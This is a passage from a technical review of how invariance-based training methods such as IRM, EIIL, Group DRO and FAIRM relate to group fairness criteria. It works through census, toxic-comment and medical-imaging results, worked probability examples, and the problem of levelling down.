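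In their experiments, the wrong penalty could do harm. On shopping reviews where the label influenced the text, a penalty encouraging independence made predictions more sensitive to swapping positive and negative adjectives. On MultiNLI, where annotators wrote sentences to fit a given label, a penalty encouraging separation greatly improved worst-group accuracy, while the independence penalty did not improve it.

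*Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) explains that IRM's own constraint suits causal prediction when environments change the inputs but not the process by which the inputs produce the label. The probability of the label given the input is then the same in every environment, which is sufficiency. In anti-causal prediction, the stable process runs from label to input, so the probability of the label given the input changes with the label's prevalence.

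### Three ways a dataset can link group and label

*Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness* (Anthis and Veitch, 2023) applies this reasoning to protected attributes. A predictor is counterfactually fair if each person would have received the same prediction had they belonged to another group. The paper describes three biases, each of which makes counterfactual fairness coincide with a different group fairness criterion.

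**Measurement error.** Suppose race affects whether the police record a crime, but not whether someone commits it. If 20% of each group reoffend and the police record 80% of the offences in one group and 40% in the other, the recorded reoffending rates are 16% and 8%. Risk factors that race does not influence have the same distribution in both groups, so a predictor based on them satisfies independence. The predictor is not calibrated to the records, because people with the same score have twice the recorded reoffending rate in the first group.

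**Selection on the label.** Suppose 20 of 100 rich people and 20 of 100 poor people have a disease. All the ill people take a laboratory test, as do 40 of the healthy rich people but only 10 of the healthy poor people. In the laboratory's data, a third of the rich people and two-thirds of the poor people are ill. A marker that appears in 90% of ill people and 10% of healthy people has the same error rates in both groups, so it satisfies separation. But 82% of the rich people with the marker are ill, compared with 95% of the poor people with it. Makar and D'Amour created the same kind of bias when they left healthy women out of their training data.

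**Selection on predictors.** Suppose 90% of people with high incomes and 60% of people with low incomes repay a loan, whichever group they belong to. High earners make up 80% of the customers a bank attracts from one group and 40% of those it attracts from the other. A score based on income is calibrated in both groups, but its error rates differ, as in the earlier example of groups A and B.

Anthis and Veitch checked the three matches on the Adult census data, with a simulated protected attribute. They added one bias at a time and measured the gaps of a counterfactually fair predictor:

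| Bias | Independence gap | Separation gap | Calibration gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement error | 0.001 | 0.091 | 0.816 |
| Selection on the label | 0.132 | 0.002 | 0.223 |
| Selection on predictors | 0.143 | 0.079 | 0.004 |

They built this predictor by training a model on the inputs and the attribute, then averaging its predictions over both values of the attribute for each person. When the training data had measurement error, the predictor's accuracy on unbiased data was 82.0%, compared with 80.3% for the model without averaging. With selection on the label, the figures were 86.6% and 85.7%. With selection on predictors, both scored 87.0%, as expected, because this selection does not change how the inputs relate to the label.

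The theory assumes that no other variable in the problem causes the protected attribute, and that the attribute's association with the label is "purely spurious". The second assumption means that once we know the attribute, the part of the input it does not affect contains all the remaining information about the label. This can fail if being a woman affects a person's career, and her career affects her income.

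The equivalence also requires faithfulness, which rules out effects that happen to cancel. This assumption is least reliable for a model trained with a fairness penalty, because cancelling effects can lower the penalty. For example, the X-ray network trained for independence made average predictions more equal by using sex in the opposite direction, so changing a patient's sex would still have changed the prediction. Veitch and colleagues therefore treat the group criteria as necessary but not sufficient for counterfactual invariance.

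It is also unclear what the counterfactual means. Anthis and Veitch do not settle whether a Black defendant, had he been white, would have grown up in the same neighbourhood and gone to the same school. This question does not arise for risk invariance, which refers only to populations with different mixes of existing people.

### Fairness and generalisation together

Li and Zhang (2024), in *FAIRM*, prove that one method can achieve both goals, if the training environments are diverse enough. It first discards every representation $\Phi$ that violates either of two conditions. For every predictor $u$ that the method is allowed to build on $\Phi$, the averages

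$$\mathbb E[u(\Phi(X))\,Y\mid e]\qquad\text{and}\qquad\mathbb E[u(\Phi(X))^2\mid e]$$

must be the same in all training environments. From the representations that remain, it chooses the one that allows the lowest average squared error.

The diversity condition is that any representation that would violate one of these equalities in some possible environment also violates one among the training environments. FAIRM then makes the same choice as it would if it were trained on every environment. Li and Zhang prove that its largest error across environments is as low as any method can guarantee for the class of problems they study. FAIRM is also calibrated in every environment, including unseen ones, if it can represent the true expected label given the features. ERM and Group DRO have neither guarantee, and their worst-case error exceeds FAIRM's by an amount that grows with the strength of the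 spurious correlations. With limited data, the differences between training environments must also be large enough to distinguish from sampling noise.

The argument relies heavily on the diversity condition, which assumes that the training data expose every unstable feature. This is a strong assumption when the only environments are two protected groups.

The two equalities are also stricter than IRM's constraint. If the allowed predictors include a constant, the first equality requires the average label to be the same in every environment. If the label is yes-or-no and the predictors are flexible enough, the two equalities together require the same joint distribution of features and label across environments, which satisfies sufficiency, separation and independence. FAIRM can then combine the criteria because it excludes the unequal prevalence that makes them conflict. It may also have to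 discard a useful feature such as income if incomes are more spread out in one group, even when income predicts the label equally well in both.

Li and Zhang tested the method on handwritten digits with a frame whose shade was correlated with the label. In the first experiment, the shade matched the label in 90% of images in one training environment and 60% in the other. FAIRM barely improved on ERM, with an error of 1.48% against 1.53% in a test environment where the shade matched only 20% of the time. In the second, with another pair of digits and training rates of 90% and 40%, FAIRM did not use the frame at all, and its error was 0.98% against 1.19% for ERM. The larger contrast between training environments made the frame easier to rule out, which is consistent with the diversity condition.

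### Choosing a penalty

Behnam and Wang (2026), in *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning*, try to select the criterion from the data. They train with penalties for separation, sufficiency and independence, and gradually give more weight to whichever is easiest to satisfy while still predicting well. They reason that enforcing the criterion that fits the true causal structure removes little predictive information, while enforcing the others removes more. The method requires labelled environments that differ in several ways, and the criterion that fits the data may not be the one that fairness requires.

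Someone who knows how the data arose can often choose a fairness criterion more directly. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (2025) distinguishes two simple cases. In the first, the label has the same probability given the inputs in every group, and only the mix of inputs differs. The best predictor from those inputs is then calibrated in each group, but we should expect its error rates to differ. In the second, people with the same label have the same distribution of inputs in every group, and only the label's prevalence differs. Every predictor based on the inputs then has equal error rates across groups, but we should expect its calibration to differ.

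The choice also depends on whether a difference in prevalence will persist where the model is used. In Makar and D'Amour's X-ray data, pneumonia was more common in women only because of the sampling. Equal error rates are a sensible target there, since a score calibrated separately for each sex would carry the sampling bias into the clinic. If pneumonia were as much more common in women at the clinic as in the data, a doctor would need to know that a score of 0.5 from the equal-error model meant a 90% chance of pneumonia for a woman and 10% for a man.

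## Experiments on fairness tasks

Invariance training helps only if the trained model stops relying on the spurious feature, whichever fairness criterion suits the problem. This is the third premise of the argument from invariance to fairness. One can test it by training a model on data in which a protected attribute predicts the label, then reversing that relation in the test data.

### IRM on toxic comments

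Adragna and colleagues ran such a test on CivilComments in 2020. They built two training environments and one test environment, all the same size. In each, half the comments were toxic, and half were about one identity, such as Black people. Comments that were both toxic and about the identity, or neither, made up 80% and 90% of the two training environments but only 10% of the test environment. These are the proportions of Coloured MNIST, with identity in place of colour. A pre-trained language model turned each comment into a vector, and a logistic regression trained by ERM or IRM predicted toxicity from it.

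The table gives accuracy in per cent and the equalised-odds gap in percentage points. The gap, measured on the reversed data, is the average of the differences in false positive and false negative rates between comments about the identity and other comments.

| Identity | ERM, training pattern | IRM, training pattern | ERM, reversed | IRM, reversed | ERM, gap | IRM, gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
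| Black | 85.3 | 80.6 | 48.2 | 58.1 | 49.6 | 29.8 |
| Muslim | 84.7 | 81.1 | 48.6 | 57.0 | 48.8 | 32.5 |
| LGBTQ | 84.4 | 78.7 | 55.7 | 60.5 | 38.2 | 23.6 |
| Neurodiverse | 83.0 | 80.3 | 63.0 | 62.5 | 26.9 | 25.0 |

IRM improved both accuracy and fairness on the reversed data for three identities, with no accuracy gain for the fourth. But in this design the fairness result is not independent of the accuracy results. Let $M$ be the model's average accuracy on comments that follow the pattern and $m$ its average accuracy on those that break it. Then

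$$\text{acc}_{\text{training}}=0.85M+0.15m,\qquad \text{acc}_{\text{reversed}}=0.1M+0.9m,\qquad \text{gap}=M-m$$

If both error rates differ in the direction the pattern suggests, the last equation holds, and the gap is the fall in accuracy divided by 0.75. For ERM and comments about Black people, accuracy fell by 37.1 points, so the formula gives a gap of 49.5. The measured gap was 49.6. All eight gaps in the table are within 1.5 points of the values the formula gives.

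The same equations show how much the models still relied on identity. For comments about Black people, ERM correctly classified about 93% of those that followed the pattern and 43% of those that broke it. For IRM, the figures were 85% and 55%, a smaller gap, although random guessing would have no gap and only 50% accuracy. Adragna and colleagues estimate that a model that ignored identity completely would reach 80% on the reversed data, so IRM closed about a third of the distance between ERM's accuracy and that figure.

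They also report a smaller demographic parity gap, 2.4 points instead of 10.3 for comments about Black people. This is hard to count as an improvement. In the reversed data, 10% of the comments about Black people are toxic and 90% of the others are, so a perfect filter would have a gap of 80 points.

A second experiment gives better evidence that IRM discourages the use of identity. Adding the identity label to the inputs lowered accuracy on the reversed data by an average of 12 points for ERM but only 3 for IRM. For the neurodiversity group, IRM was now more accurate than ERM (56.8% against 47.0%). ERM had probably done well on this group at first because the text contained only weak clues to the identity, which left IRM little to correct.

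IRM appears to have used comment length instead of identity. The researchers replaced each comment's vector with either the sum or the average of its word vectors, again including the identity label. Unlike the average, the sum grows with the number of words. IRM scored 62.3% on the reversed data with sums, but 50.0% on both the training and the reversed data with averages, as if it had found nothing invariant.

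This test doesn't isolate length completely, because averaging also makes the text inputs much smaller than the identity label. The model can use them only with large weights, which the training penalised. But if length is the explanation, IRM did what it was designed to do and still produced a poor toxicity filter. Length had a stable relation to toxicity on these news sites, but Adragna and colleagues expect it to predict toxicity less well on Twitter, which limits comment length.

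The tuning also inflates both methods' results. Adragna and colleagues tried 50 combinations of settings and chose the one with the best accuracy on the training and test environments together, which nobody could do before deployment.

### A census with the incomes reversed

Those environments came with the data. Creager and colleagues tested the full EIIL procedure, including inference, on a modified version of the Adult census data that they call Adult-Confounded. They resampled people so that membership of four subgroups strongly predicted a high income in training and predicted the opposite at test:

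| Subgroup | High income, original training data | Adult-Confounded, training | Adult-Confounded, test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Black men | 31% | 94% | 6% |
| Non-Black women | 11% | 6% | 94% |
| Black men | 19% | 94% | 6% |
| Black women | 6% | 6% | 94% |

The modified rates depend only on sex, so sex is the only spurious feature, although the subgroups also involve race. A model that predicted income from sex alone would score 94% in training and 6% at test.

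ERM scored 31.1% at test, adversarial reweighting 61.3% and EIIL 78.8%. About two-thirds of the people in Adult are men, so about 65% of the test set has a low income. A model that always predicts a low income would therefore score about 65%, which is better than adversarial reweighting but about 14 points worse than EIIL.

Creager and colleagues then removed parts of the method, in a separate set of runs (accuracy in per cent):

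| Version | Training | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Full EIIL | 68.7 | 79.8 |
| Inferred environments, no invariance penalty | 78.6 | 69.2 |
| IRM penalty, random environments | 94.7 | 17.6 |

Random environments have the same relation between sex and income, so the penalty has no difference to penalise. With them, the model scored about as well in training as it would have by using sex alone. As on Coloured MNIST, the inferred environments helped even without the penalty, because each person in the smaller environment counted for more. Adding the penalty gained another 10.6 points. This is the clearest evidence in the paper that an invariance penalty can reduce a model's reliance on a protected attribute.

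The conditions were favourable to EIIL, though. With rates of 94% and 6%, an ordinary model mostly makes mistakes on people who break the pattern, and EIIL relies on its reference model making such mistakes. The difference between men and women is much smaller in the original census. Each method also had 20 evaluations on the test data to choose its settings, and EIIL was somewhat sensitive to how many training steps used the penalty.

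As a second benefit, Creager and colleagues report that the calibration curves of the four subgroups matched better under EIIL than under adversarial reweighting. They measured this on the training data, where it is hard to reconcile with the first benefit. In those data, the odds of a high income are 94 to 6 for men and 6 to 94 for women. If a score contained no information about sex beyond what income itself reveals, Bayes' rule would make the odds of a high income at any given score about 245 times higher for men. A given score can correspond to the same chance of a high income for both sexes only if the score uses sex or something linked to it, or if it predicts income almost perfectly. EIIL's model had a training accuracy of only 69%, so its better-matched curves may be a sign that it still used sex.

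### A gain without inference or invariance

On the full CivilComments dataset, EIIL raised worst-group accuracy from 61.6% to 67.0%, while average accuracy fell from 92.0% to 90.5%. Group DRO with identity labels reached 69.8% on the worst group. EIIL seems to recover about two-thirds of the benefit of those labels without using them in training.

The paper's appendix, however, reports that Creager and colleagues tuned the reference model together with the final one, by worst-group accuracy on a group-labelled validation set. This selected a constant classifier as the reference model. Because it gives every comment the same prediction, it misclassifies every comment in one class, so the two inferred environments were simply the toxic and the non-toxic comments. The appendix acknowledges that the method had become Group DRO with the class label as the environment.

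The gain therefore came from giving more weight to one class, and a simpler method gives about the same gain. In *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) trained a slightly different language model on the same task and raised its worst-group accuracy from 61.3% to 67.5% by drawing toxic and non-toxic comments equally often. IRM could not have used this partition, since each environment contained only one label.

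EIIL's gain on Waterbirds also came from Group DRO, although there the inferred environments did reflect the backgrounds. Since Group DRO does not impose invariance, the Waterbirds result supports inferring groups, and the CivilComments result supports class balancing. Neither is much evidence about whether invariance serves fairness. The paper's only other evidence on that question comes from digits, a synthetic regression and Adult-Confounded, and researchers built the spurious relation into the data for all three.

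### What balancing and tuning achieve

Idrissi and colleagues asked how much of the progress on worst-group accuracy needs special methods at all. They compared Group DRO and Just Train Twice with plain balancing, which either draws the smaller classes or groups more often or discards examples from the larger ones. All methods used a group-labelled validation set to choose settings. The averages cover CelebA, Waterbirds, MultiNLI and CivilComments (worst-group accuracy in per cent):

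| Method | Group labels in training | CivilComments | Average of four |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | No | 61.3 | 73.5 |
| Just Train Twice | No | 67.8 | 74.1 |
| Classes drawn equally often | No | 67.5 | 76.2 |
| Groups drawn equally often | Yes | 72.0 | 78.4 |
| Larger groups cut to equal size | Yes | 71.8 | 78.8 |
| Group DRO | Yes | 69.9 | 80.5 |

Group DRO's lead comes from MultiNLI. On the other three datasets, it averages 81.3%, while cutting the groups to equal size averages 82.2%. But discarding data can hurt performance. Cutting the classes to equal size, without regard to groups, reduced worst-group accuracy on CivilComments to 51.2%.

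Tuning mattered more than the choice of method. Choosing settings by average accuracy lowered the four-dataset averages by 10 to 24 points, while the largest gain over ERM in the table is 7 points. The researchers' tuned ERM also reached 85.5% on the worst group of Waterbirds, well above the results Creager and colleagues had reported for ERM and EIIL. A weakly tuned baseline can therefore make a method look much better than it is.

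### How the penalty can miss the invariant feature

IRMv1 checks only whether rescaling the outputs would lower the loss, and it can also fail even with suitable environments and unlimited data. In *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) found a simple case where satisfying this check leads to a worse result than ordinary training.

Their example reduces Coloured MNIST to two binary features. Shape disagrees with the label 10% of the time in every environment. Colour disagrees 20% of the time in one training environment and 25% in the other. Labels are $+1$ and $-1$. Suppose the model's output always has the sign that shape suggests, with size $a$ if colour agrees with shape and $b$ if it does not. If colour disagrees with the label in a share $\beta$ of cases, the penalty for squared error is zero when

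$$(0.9-0.8\beta)\,a^2+(0.1+0.8\beta)\,b^2=(0.9-\beta)\,a+(\beta-0.1)\,b$$

The invariant solution is $a=b=0.8$, which ignores colour. But $a=0.956$ and $b=0.294$ also satisfy the equation, and the model with these values is much more confident when colour agrees with shape. Because $\beta$ enters the equation only linearly, any $(a,b)$ that satisfies it in two environments satisfies it in every other environment of this kind, so adding environments cannot rule out the second solution. This solution has a lower training loss than the invariant one, so minimising the objective favours it.

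| Model | Loss, colour wrong 20% | Loss, colour wrong 25% | Loss, colour wrong 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Full invariance constraint | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| IRMv1 with a very strong penalty | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |

All three models make the same yes-or-no predictions, so they are equally accurate and differ only in confidence. This kind of failure would not show up in worst-group accuracy, but it matters for sufficiency, which depends on how often the outcome occurs at a given score in each group.

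When Kamath and colleagues trained real networks on digits with these proportions, IRMv1 and ERM had about the same test loss. IRMv1 did clearly better with the original Coloured MNIST proportions, but choosing the settings by the training objective still gave a model with a higher test loss than one that always outputs zero.

The number of environments also matters. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) studies a linear model with normally distributed features, $d$ of them spurious. With more than $d$ environments, and barring coincidences, IRM finds the best invariant predictor. With $d$ or fewer, some predictor that uses spurious features satisfies the full constraint and has a lower loss, so IRM selects it. EIIL infers two environments, which in this model is enough to remove one spurious feature. Arjovsky and colleagues found that two environments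 were often enough in their experiments, but Coloured MNIST has only one spurious feature.

For nonlinear models, Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that ignores the spurious features near the training data and uses them everywhere else. With many spurious features, almost all the training examples fall in the region where the predictor ignores them, so the penalty is close to zero. In a sufficiently different environment, the predictor gives the same answers as ERM for almost every example. The proof shows that such a predictor exists and scores well on the objective, but not that training would produce it. The Coloured MNIST results suggest that training sometimes avoids it.

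### Tests on new domains and hospitals

Larger comparisons have mostly found little advantage over ordinary training (ERM). *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared nine methods, including IRM and Group DRO, on seven image datasets, using 45,900 trained networks and the same number of randomly chosen settings for each method. Carefully tuned ERM matched or beat the best published results. On PACS, which mixes photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, it averaged 85.7% accuracy on the unseen style, compared with 84.5% for the previous best method.

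This is weaker evidence against the third premise than it may seem. As Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz point out, in most of these datasets a new domain changes how the images look but probably not how they relate to the label. A sketch of a dog is still labelled "dog", so there may be no misleading feature for IRM to remove. The benchmark shows that invariance training seldom helps on ordinary image problems, but it is less informative about what the training does when a spurious relation reverses.

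*An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues, 2021) tested this second case on hospital data. One task was to predict which of 30,680 intensive-care patients would die in hospital. The researchers dropped patients from the records until the death rates were 60% to 80% for men and 5% to 15% for women in the three training regions, and 10% for men and 50% for women in the test region. The table gives AUC in the test region, with settings chosen using the training regions.

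| Inputs | ERM | IRM | Group DRO | Trained on the test region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the patient's sex | 0.766 | 0.760 | 0.776 | 0.886 |
| With the patient's sex | 0.652 | 0.648 | 0.657 | 0.896 |

IRM lost as much performance as ERM when the inputs included sex. In the experiment on toxic comments, by contrast, adding the identity label barely reduced its performance. Of the eight methods that Zhang and colleagues compared, few had a clearly smaller gap than ERM between the true-positive rates for men and women, and those few predicted less well overall. In their comparison, no method improved both fairness and performance, either on these records or on chest X-rays.

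They suggest that Adragna and colleagues got a different result because they created the correlation by flipping labels. But Adragna and colleagues say they set the proportions of comments in each environment and added no label noise, so their design also looks like sampling bias. The studies also used different models and different ways of choosing settings, and no experiment here has distinguished between these explanations.

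Another experiment by Zhang and colleagues shows how much the choice of settings can matter. They added a feature that agreed with the outcome about 90% of the time in training and 10% at test. When they chose settings on the training regions, ERM had an AUC of 0.305 and IRM 0.347, both worse than chance. When they chose settings on a separate region where the feature was random, the AUCs rose to 0.678 and 0.733. The better validation data therefore improved AUC by almost 0.4, compared with about 0.05 from using IRM instead of ERM. ERM scored about 0.87 without the misleading feature, so neither model had learned to ignore it.

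The pattern is similar in medical imaging. *MEDFAIR* (Zong, Yang and Hospedales, 2022) compared eleven methods on ten datasets. The methods designed to reduce bias did not make outcomes significantly fairer than ERM did, on familiar data or on data from new sources, but the rule for choosing the final model had a large effect. *MEDFAIR* covers many kinds of bias mitigation, so its result is not specific to invariance.

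Much of this evidence predates today's large pre-trained models. *FairMedFM* (2024) benchmarks the fairness of 20 such models on 17 medical imaging datasets, and describes the evaluation of their fairness as still at an early stage. Delzer and Bender (2026) describe the results of independent benchmarks as still mixed, with ERM sometimes matching or beating specialised methods.

Even when a model has invariant features, they may not be enough on their own. In *Why Invariance is Not Enough for Biomedical Domain Generalization*, Diaz, Golland and colleagues (2026) trained networks to outline anatomical structures in three-dimensional medical scans, using a pre-trained model whose features hardly change with the scanner or imaging method. Training on those features alone did no better than training on the original images with many random alterations.

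Their explanation is that stable features leave out useful information. The best predictor that uses only stable features has the same expected loss in every environment, and adding the unstable features makes a lower loss possible in each one. However, the theorem allows a different predictor in each environment. A single predictor that uses unstable features can still do worse when their relation to the label reverses, as happens with colour in Coloured MNIST.

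Diaz and colleagues therefore give the network both the original image and the stable features, and randomly hide some of these inputs during training. Sometimes only the stable features remain, so the network has to learn to use them. The method performed well across several changes of scanner, hospital and disease severity, but the study measured accuracy on new kinds of scan, not differences between groups of patients.

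## When invariance does not help the worst group

Even if invariance training works as intended and the new model no longer uses the unstable feature, the argument from invariance to fairness still depends on its first and fourth premises. The first is that the worst group suffers because of such a feature, and the fourth is that removing the feature raises the group's accuracy. Either premise can be false, even with true group labels and unlimited data.

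### A feature that is more reliable for one group

In a simple example, groups A and B are equally large. In each group, half the people have the label 1, and half have the value 1 for the only available feature. The feature matches the label for 90% of people in A and 60% in B, so these are also the accuracies of a model that predicts that the label equals the feature.

The invariance constraint rules out this model because, when the feature is 1, the label is 1 for 90% of group A but only 60% of group B. Any representation that distinguishes people by the feature violates the constraint, so only a constant prediction remains, with 50% accuracy in both groups. This closes the gap, but A loses 40 points of accuracy and B loses ten, because the feature was also helping to predict B's labels, though less than A's.

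Group DRO would keep the feature. It would assign a probability of 60% to the label that the feature suggests, which is correct for B and too cautious for A. Accuracy would stay at 90% for A and 60% for B.

Invariance can help if there is another predictive feature. If a second feature agrees with the label for 75% of people in both groups, the invariant model relies on it and B gains 15 points. If it agrees for only 55%, B loses five points. Invariance helps the worst group only if the remaining features predict that group's labels better than the original model did. Coloured MNIST and Waterbirds meet this condition because their designers made sure the digit or the bird was informative.

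Khani and Liang (2020) proved in *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately* that, for linear models with more parameters than training examples, removing a spurious feature can reduce accuracy even when the remaining features determine the outcome exactly. Many solutions fit the training data in such models, and removing a feature changes which one training selects.

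For example, suppose the outcome is the sum of two features, and a third, spurious feature equals that sum. Everyone in the training data has the values 1, 0 and 1 for these features, and training picks the smallest weights that fit. Without the spurious feature, all the weight goes on the first feature, so the model predicts 0 for someone whose first two features are 0 and 1, although the true outcome is 1. With the spurious feature, half the weight goes on that feature and the prediction is 0.5. Removing it doubles the error for this person and does not change the predictions for people like those in the training data. Khani and Liang found that such losses can occur even in balanced datasets.

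### When the relation is reversed

Now suppose the feature agrees with the label for only 10% of group B. If A is the larger group, ordinary training follows the feature and is wrong for nine-tenths of B. Invariance then helps B a good deal, but telling the model each person's group helps much more, because it can follow the feature in A and do the opposite in B (accuracy in per cent):

| Model | A, 90% agreement | B, 60% agreement | A, 90% agreement | B, 10% agreement |
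|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the feature | 90 | 60 | 90 | 10 |
| Invariant | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Told the group | 90 | 60 | 90 | 90 |

Wang, Hsu and colleagues (2020), in *To Split or Not to Split*, worked out how much separate models for each group can gain over a single model that does not know the group. They judge both options by the worse-off group. Let $y_A(x)$ and $y_B(x)$ be the probabilities of the label 1 at input $x$ in the two groups, and let the loss be the average distance between the prediction and the true probability. If the inputs have the same distribution in both groups, the benefit of separate models is

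$$\tfrac12\,\mathbb E\,\big|y_A(X)-y_B(X)\big|$$

In the reversed example this is half of 0.8, or 0.4. In the original example it is 0.15, because separate models give better probabilities even though their yes-or-no predictions stay the same. There is no benefit if the relation is the same in both groups. There is also no benefit if the inputs fully reveal the group, because a single model can then treat the groups differently.

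Separate models also satisfy sufficiency here. In the original example, the scores in A are 0.9 and 0.1, the scores in B are 0.6 and 0.4, and each is correct in the only group where it occurs. The loss of accuracy therefore comes from requiring invariance of a model that does not take the group as an input. This loss is often unavoidable in domain generalisation, because a model cannot learn a separate rule for a hospital that was not in its training data. If the groups were present in training, the model can use the group as an input where the law allows it. Wang and colleagues note that using a sensitive attribute can be illegal in hiring but legal and ethical in healthcare.

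Training a separate model for each group also leaves each model with less data. Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, found in preliminary tests that separate models made more errors in every group for this reason. In the simulations of *To Pool or Not To Pool* (2024), a shared model was almost always better for the smaller groups, whose data were similar enough to the largest group's for pooling to help. One compromise, from *Decoupled classifiers for fair and efficient machine learning* (2017), is to train several candidate models for each group and choose the combination with the lowest joint loss, which can include a penalty for differences between groups.

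One can also infer the groups and give each its own model instead of requiring invariance across them. *Demographic-Agnostic Fairness without Harm* (2025) learns the groups and their models together, with the aim that no group would do better with a shared model or another group's model. Group assignment has to depend only on the inputs, because a new person's label is unknown. EIIL's environments would not work here because EIIL assigns people to them partly by label.

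### Several causes of the same score

The 60% agreement in group B does not reveal why the feature works badly there. Suppose it really agrees with the label for 90% of people in both groups, but a hospital has recorded the wrong label for 37.5% of group B. The recorded agreement is then

$$0.9\times0.625+0.1\times0.375=0.6$$

The feature is as good for B as for A, yet the constraint discards it, and B's true accuracy drops from 90% to 50%.

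The data would look the same if the labels were right but a device misread the feature for 37.5% of B. They would also look the same if the feature had the opposite meaning for 37.5% of B, perhaps because those people have another form of the disease. The constraint treats all three cases alike, but each needs a different remedy:

| Cause of low accuracy in the group | Effect of invariance | What helps |
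|---|---|---|
| A shortcut that fails for the group, when a more reliable feature exists | Raises accuracy | Invariance training or Group DRO |
| Too few examples | Often none, because a network that fits its training data has no gap there | More, and more varied, examples |
| Wrong labels | May discard a good feature | Correcting the labels |
| Less informative measurements | May discard a weak but useful feature | Better or additional measurements |
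| A relation that really differs | May discard a useful feature | Telling the model the group, or the variable behind the difference |

Chen and colleagues distinguish some of these causes by splitting each group's expected error into three parts, $N_a+B_a+V_a$. The noise $N_a$ is the error of the best possible predictions from the available features and group membership. The bias $B_a$ is the extra error of the model's typical prediction across many possible training sets, and the variance $V_a$ is the extra error due to the particular training set. A shortcut that fails for a group adds to its bias, a shortage of examples adds mainly to its variance, and wrong labels or poor measurements add to its noise.

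In the original two-group example, the noise is 10% in A and 40% in B, and a model that follows the feature has no bias or variance. Chen and colleagues prove that when noise differs between groups, no model can have the same expected error in both without new information or added bias or variance. The constant prediction equalises the errors at 50% by adding 40 percentage points in A and 10 in B.

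They also applied the analysis to the Adult census data. The gap between men's and women's false negative rates shrank by 40% when the training set grew from 1,000 to 10,000 people, so part of the gap was due to variance. To estimate how much would remain with more data, they fitted curves of the form $\alpha n^{-\beta}+\delta$, where $n$ is the number of examples and $\delta$ is the error that remains with unlimited data. They estimated that gaps of about 4 points in false negative rates and 8 points in false positive rates would remain.

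Noise probably explains some of this remainder. One estimate put the lowest achievable error rate at 10% to 19% for men and 4% to 7% for women. Among people in managerial jobs, the model missed 41% of the high-earning women and 16% of the high-earning men. Chen and colleagues suggest that the recorded variables describe men's managerial salaries better than women's, and that finer job categories could help.

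Poor measurements can affect groups unequally even without a shortcut. *Feature Noise Induces Loss Discrepancy Across Groups* (2019) explains that noise in a feature flattens a fitted regression line, which pulls predictions towards the population average. The error is largest for groups whose own average is far from the population's.

One can check whether a relation really differs between groups by training a model with and without the group attribute and comparing the losses in each group. *When Machine Learning Gets Personal* (2025) uses this comparison to test whether the attribute helps every group or harms some.

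### Levelling down

Levelling down means reaching equality by making some groups worse off and none better off. In the original example, someone who knows the groups could reverse the predictions for a random 37.5% of group A. Both groups would then have 60% accuracy and equal error rates for each label, so the model would satisfy separation without benefiting anyone in B.

According to *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023), this happens because a fairness constraint requires equality without specifying a level. If the worst group cannot improve, the most accurate way to satisfy the constraint is to lower performance on the other groups. The paper makes an exception for models that are not expressive enough to treat groups differently, but this exception does not always hold. In the two-group example, a model that is not given the group can equalise accuracy only at 50%, which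 hurts both groups.

The same thing happens in computer vision. In *Leveling Down in Computer Vision*, Zietlow, Lohaus and colleagues (2022) tested seven kinds of fairness method on CelebA, including oversampling, penalties for unequal error rates and adversarial training to hide gender. Every method lowered accuracy for both men and women, averaged over 13 labels. Most reduced the usual measures of unfairness because accuracy fell more in the group where it had been higher.

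Zietlow and colleagues trace this to the problem that Group DRO had with its default settings, which is that a large network leaves no gap between groups on the training data to correct. On new data, the gap comes almost entirely from variance. Anything that makes the network worse can reduce this gap, since a random or constant classifier has the same error rates for every group.

If variance is the problem, more varied examples should help. Zietlow and colleagues repeatedly identified the worst group on held-out data and added artificial images of that group to the training data, using an image generator to blend similar photographs. With four groups defined by gender and label, this raised the lowest group accuracy from 61.7% to 68.1%, averaged over 32 labels, but lowered overall accuracy from 87.4% to 85.8%. Adding the same kind of images for all groups left the lowest group accuracy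 at 61.8%, so the gain depended on targeting the worst group.

When the only groups were men and women and the training set had 10,000 images, the method raised the worse group's accuracy by a quarter of a percentage point, but the gap in true-positive rates grew from 23 to 25 points. Someone who looked only at the gap would have rejected the model, even though it was slightly more accurate for the worse group. Zietlow and colleagues therefore recommend judging models by the worst group's error and collecting more data for that group.

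Their experiments did not include IRM or Group DRO, so they do not show that every method levels down. Group DRO has more than doubled worst-group accuracy on the same dataset when its groups combined gender with the label.

In *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, Tomar (2025) compared methods on four prediction tasks from US census surveys and found levelling down in one method but not in others. That method equalised error rates by giving each group its own cut-off for a positive prediction. It lowered overall accuracy and accuracy in the worst race-and-sex group by 13.3 points each. On a measure that gives both labels equal weight, the losses were 5.7 points overall and 3.2 points in the worst group.

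Tomar's explanation is that equal error rates have to be achievable in every group, so the hardest group to predict limits all the others. The remaining methods, which reweight or mix the training examples, showed no such effect beyond normal variation between runs. An audit that measures accuracy would catch most of the damage, because only 1.7% of the cases where the cut-offs narrowed a gap were within a point of the ordinary model's accuracy.

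Levelling down can also reduce access to opportunities. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025) examined a system that Meta introduced under a legal settlement to reduce differences in who sees certain ads. The system improved the required measures, but it raised advertisers' costs, so people saw fewer ads for opportunities.

### Reducing the largest error instead

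Minimax fairness minimises the error of the worst group without requiring the other groups to match it. Diana, Gill and colleagues (2020), in *Minimax Group Fairness*, point out that every group's error is at least as low under the minimax solution as under any solution that equalises errors. If every group has error $g'$ under an equal-error solution, then $g'$ is also that solution's largest error. The minimax solution's largest error is at most $g'$, so every group's error is at most $g'$.

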